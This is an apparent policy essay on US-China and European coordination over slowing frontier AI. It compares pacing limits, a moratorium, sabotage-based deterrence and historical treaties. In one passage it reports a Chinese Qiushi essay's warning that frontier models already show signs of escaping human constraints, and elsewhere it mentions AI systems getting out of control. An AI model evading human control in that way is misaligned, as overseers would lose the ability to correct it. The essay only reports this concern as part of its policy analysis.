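Whether pacing protects incumbents depends on which limit governments choose. Expensive audits for every developer would hurt small companies most. A freeze on computing power would protect whoever already has the most chips. A waiting period for frontier models only would mainly slow the leaders and give competitors time to catch up. A regulator that wanted to avoid favouring Anthropic could therefore set limits by capability and exempt companies well behind the frontier.

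The same choice matters between countries. If the United States is three months ahead and both countries slow to half speed, the difference in capability stays the same, but China will need six months instead of three to reach the current American level. If both countries instead agree on a ceiling that the United States has already reached, China can continue at full speed and catch up in three months. China would prefer the ceiling, and the United States would prefer the speed limit. OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities is closer to a ceiling.

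Amodei clearly wants the United States to stay ahead. He argues that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he calls for continued restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei now supports three bills on chip controls.

Chinese officials rejected the September plan within two days. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry calling it further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The foreign ministry complained about "fearmongering", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026), which also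 quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asking what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help on safety while restricting its computing power.

Neither American nor Chinese policy limits the pace of AI development. Trump is reluctant to give up speed, and by late November his administration had adopted the tighter rules on rented chips that Amodei wanted, but not a slowdown. In China, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). A speed limit on AI that improves AI would restrict that plan. The EU would find a limit easiest to accept because it has few frontier developers to slow down, although its leaders also want a more competitive industry.

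### A moratorium

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed proposal for a moratorium. A broader public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists widely agreed that it could be done safely.

A moratorium conflicts more with American policy than with Chinese policy because it would remove the main advantage that Washington hopes to gain from its lead. China could continue spreading AI through its economy with existing models, although Chinese developers would have to give up their most ambitious goals. Europe, which has little frontier industry, would lose the chance to build one.

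Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants AI's medical and economic benefits and fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Supporters of a moratorium reply that the danger is the same whoever builds the system. Their argument requires China to halt too, so an American halt alone would satisfy neither side.

### Sabotage instead of agreement

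Rivals might restrain each other without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state watches the other's AI projects. If one state appears close to building a system that would give it control over the other, the threatened state sabotages the project. It could begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, attack power plants or data centres. If both states expect this, neither has much to gain from rushing to build superintelligence.

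The proposal requires no treaty or foreign inspectors, and large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. It also recommends making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities.

Deterrence depends on knowing when the rival has crossed a line. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a decisive advance in AI might be a new algorithm running in an ordinary data centre. A government could attack a harmless project if it acted early, or act too late if it waited for certainty. The threat of attack would also encourage both sides to disperse and hide their chips.

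Sabotage may achieve less than its supporters expect. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of a model's weights or the knowledge of the people who trained it, so it would only delay development. It could also start a war. Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a country using sabotage would have to strike first, over a danger it could not fully prove. Washington and Beijing might each doubt that the other would take that risk. Europe would have little control over either country's decision, even if a target was an American company's cluster on European territory.

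Fudenberg and Koh cite the proposal as a possible way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Sabotage may be more useful as a last resort within an agreement than as a substitute for one. With an agreement, inspectors could provide evidence of a violation before anyone attacked, and each side would know which activities the other had agreed to allow.

### Four precedents

#### The nuclear hotline

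The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union worked because it limited no weapons and both governments had just seen the danger of slow messages in the Cuban missile crisis. Neither could gain much by refusing to install it. An AI incident channel would also require few concessions, and the attacks of summer 2026 gave governments a reason to want one. But the American and Soviet governments controlled their own missiles and would usually have known about an accident first. A company is likely to be the first to know about an AI incident, so the channel needs a national law that requires companies to report incidents.

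#### Nuclear arms control

Nuclear arms control worked when each side could count the other's weapons and had enough of its own to give some up safely. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* uses the example of nuclear verification to argue that similar technology could let the United States and China control the pace of AI development without naive trust.

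AI meets only some of these conditions. Inspectors can count chips in declared data centres, but they cannot yet reliably tell what the chips are doing. The United States and China also have very unequal computing power, which makes equal limits hard to define. Even good inspections depend on politics. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

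#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted the violation in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose trade secrets and biodefence research.

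The conditions that made this treaty easy to break also apply to AI. Dangerous research can take place in small sites that look ordinary, and companies have valuable secrets to protect. The temptation to cheat may be greater with AI. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, partly because it doubted their military value, but few governments doubt the value of advanced AI. The convention has still made biological weapons illegitimate, and no country openly claims to have them. A ban on certain uses of AI might have a similar effect even without inspectors.

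#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Few companies made them, and substitutes were available or in development. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the chemicals in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one banned chemical. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted.

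Advanced chips also come from very few factories, so a group of countries could refuse to supply anyone who stayed outside an AI agreement. Regular updates helped the protocol cover new chemicals, and they would help an AI agreement keep up with better algorithms. But training a model leaves no trace in the air, and there is no safe substitute for a system valued mainly for being more powerful than a rival's. The protocol is therefore a better guide to organising an agreement than to persuading the United States and China to sign one.

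### Before or after a crisis?

Chatham House argues that lasting governance of AI may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating. It sees no incentive for Washington to accept international limits on American companies when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept intrusive checks, the United Nations lacks the power to enforce rules, and governments increasingly disagree about basic facts. This fits most of the record, but it overlooks one American interest in international limits, which is that domestic law cannot stop a Chinese developer from releasing dangerous weights.

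The attacks of summer 2026 were a small crisis, followed by two small agreements: the American companies promised outside audits, and Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel. Neither limits AI development. A larger disaster might produce a larger agreement, but it might also destroy trust, particularly if one government mistook an accident for an attack, and the damage could be irreversible. Governments also cannot invent reliable verification in the week after a disaster, which gives even people who accept Chatham House's prediction a practical reason to agree with the July letter.

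Others think fear of losing control is already changing what governments want. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same dangers as American researchers. The *Qiushi* essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten humanity's survival. It also says no country can manage such risks alone.

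According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. On 20 November, four days after the essay appeared, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails" on AI.

The essay is evidence of concern, but it may express only the journal's view, and it does not call for slower development. Much of its criticism is that export controls and exclusive clubs of countries prevent cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Trump has not described his guardrails in detail. Fear has made both governments more willing to talk about losing control of AI, but neither has yet offered to give up anything important.

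### When a bad agreement is worse than none

Some sceptics worry more about a weak agreement than about having none. A cautious country might slow down while its rival cheated, and the public might believe that governments had solved the problem. The Biological Weapons Convention offers some support for this worry. Chatham House also warns that negotiating by consensus can weaken an agreement until everyone can accept it.

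A bad deal on warnings or test methods would mostly waste time, because a government that cheated would gain little. Common test results could do more harm if governments trusted a model because it had passed a poor test. A pacing agreement or moratorium could do the most harm if one side secretly broke it, so either would need to give each side a clear right to leave if verification failed.

Weak agreements could also delay better ones. A president could point to a hotline as proof that he had dealt with AI, just as a company could point to a 14-day wait. However, the US-Soviet hotline and the 1963 test ban did not prevent the larger nuclear treaties that followed.

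### Would a deal without Europe be enough?

Dean Ball argued in July that a pacing agreement could begin with just the United States and China. Nearly all frontier developers are in those two countries, and two governments can negotiate faster than thirty. A coalition of democracies without China would be much less useful. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to Amodei's preference for starting with such a coalition, on the grounds that an engineered disease or an AI system out of control would not stop at the coalition's borders.

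Europe's absence would matter more under stricter limits. The United States and China can run an incident channel without Europe. A ceiling on the largest training runs could probably begin without Europe too, since it has few clusters of that size. But the draft moratorium would ban runs that a thousand chips can finish in about a month, and a company could rent that many chips in Finland if Europe stayed outside the agreement.

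Europe could also help verify an agreement in ways that neither of the other two easily can. The AI Office can legally demand documents from American and Chinese developers that serve the EU market, so it could check some of what the two governments tell each other. Chatham House doubts that Brussels has much influence, because Europe has few frontier companies and the EU set aside only €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act. The office could examine a few leading models with that money, but it could not monitor the world's data centres.

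European lithography machines would give the EU more influence. The Dutch government could help inspectors learn where the most advanced chip factories are, and it could refuse machines or maintenance to a country that broke the agreement. Refusal alone would give China no reason to join, because the Netherlands already keeps its best machines out of China. An offer to sell China some of them under inspection might give it one. But that offer would conflict with American export controls, and making it without Washington's consent would cause a serious dispute.
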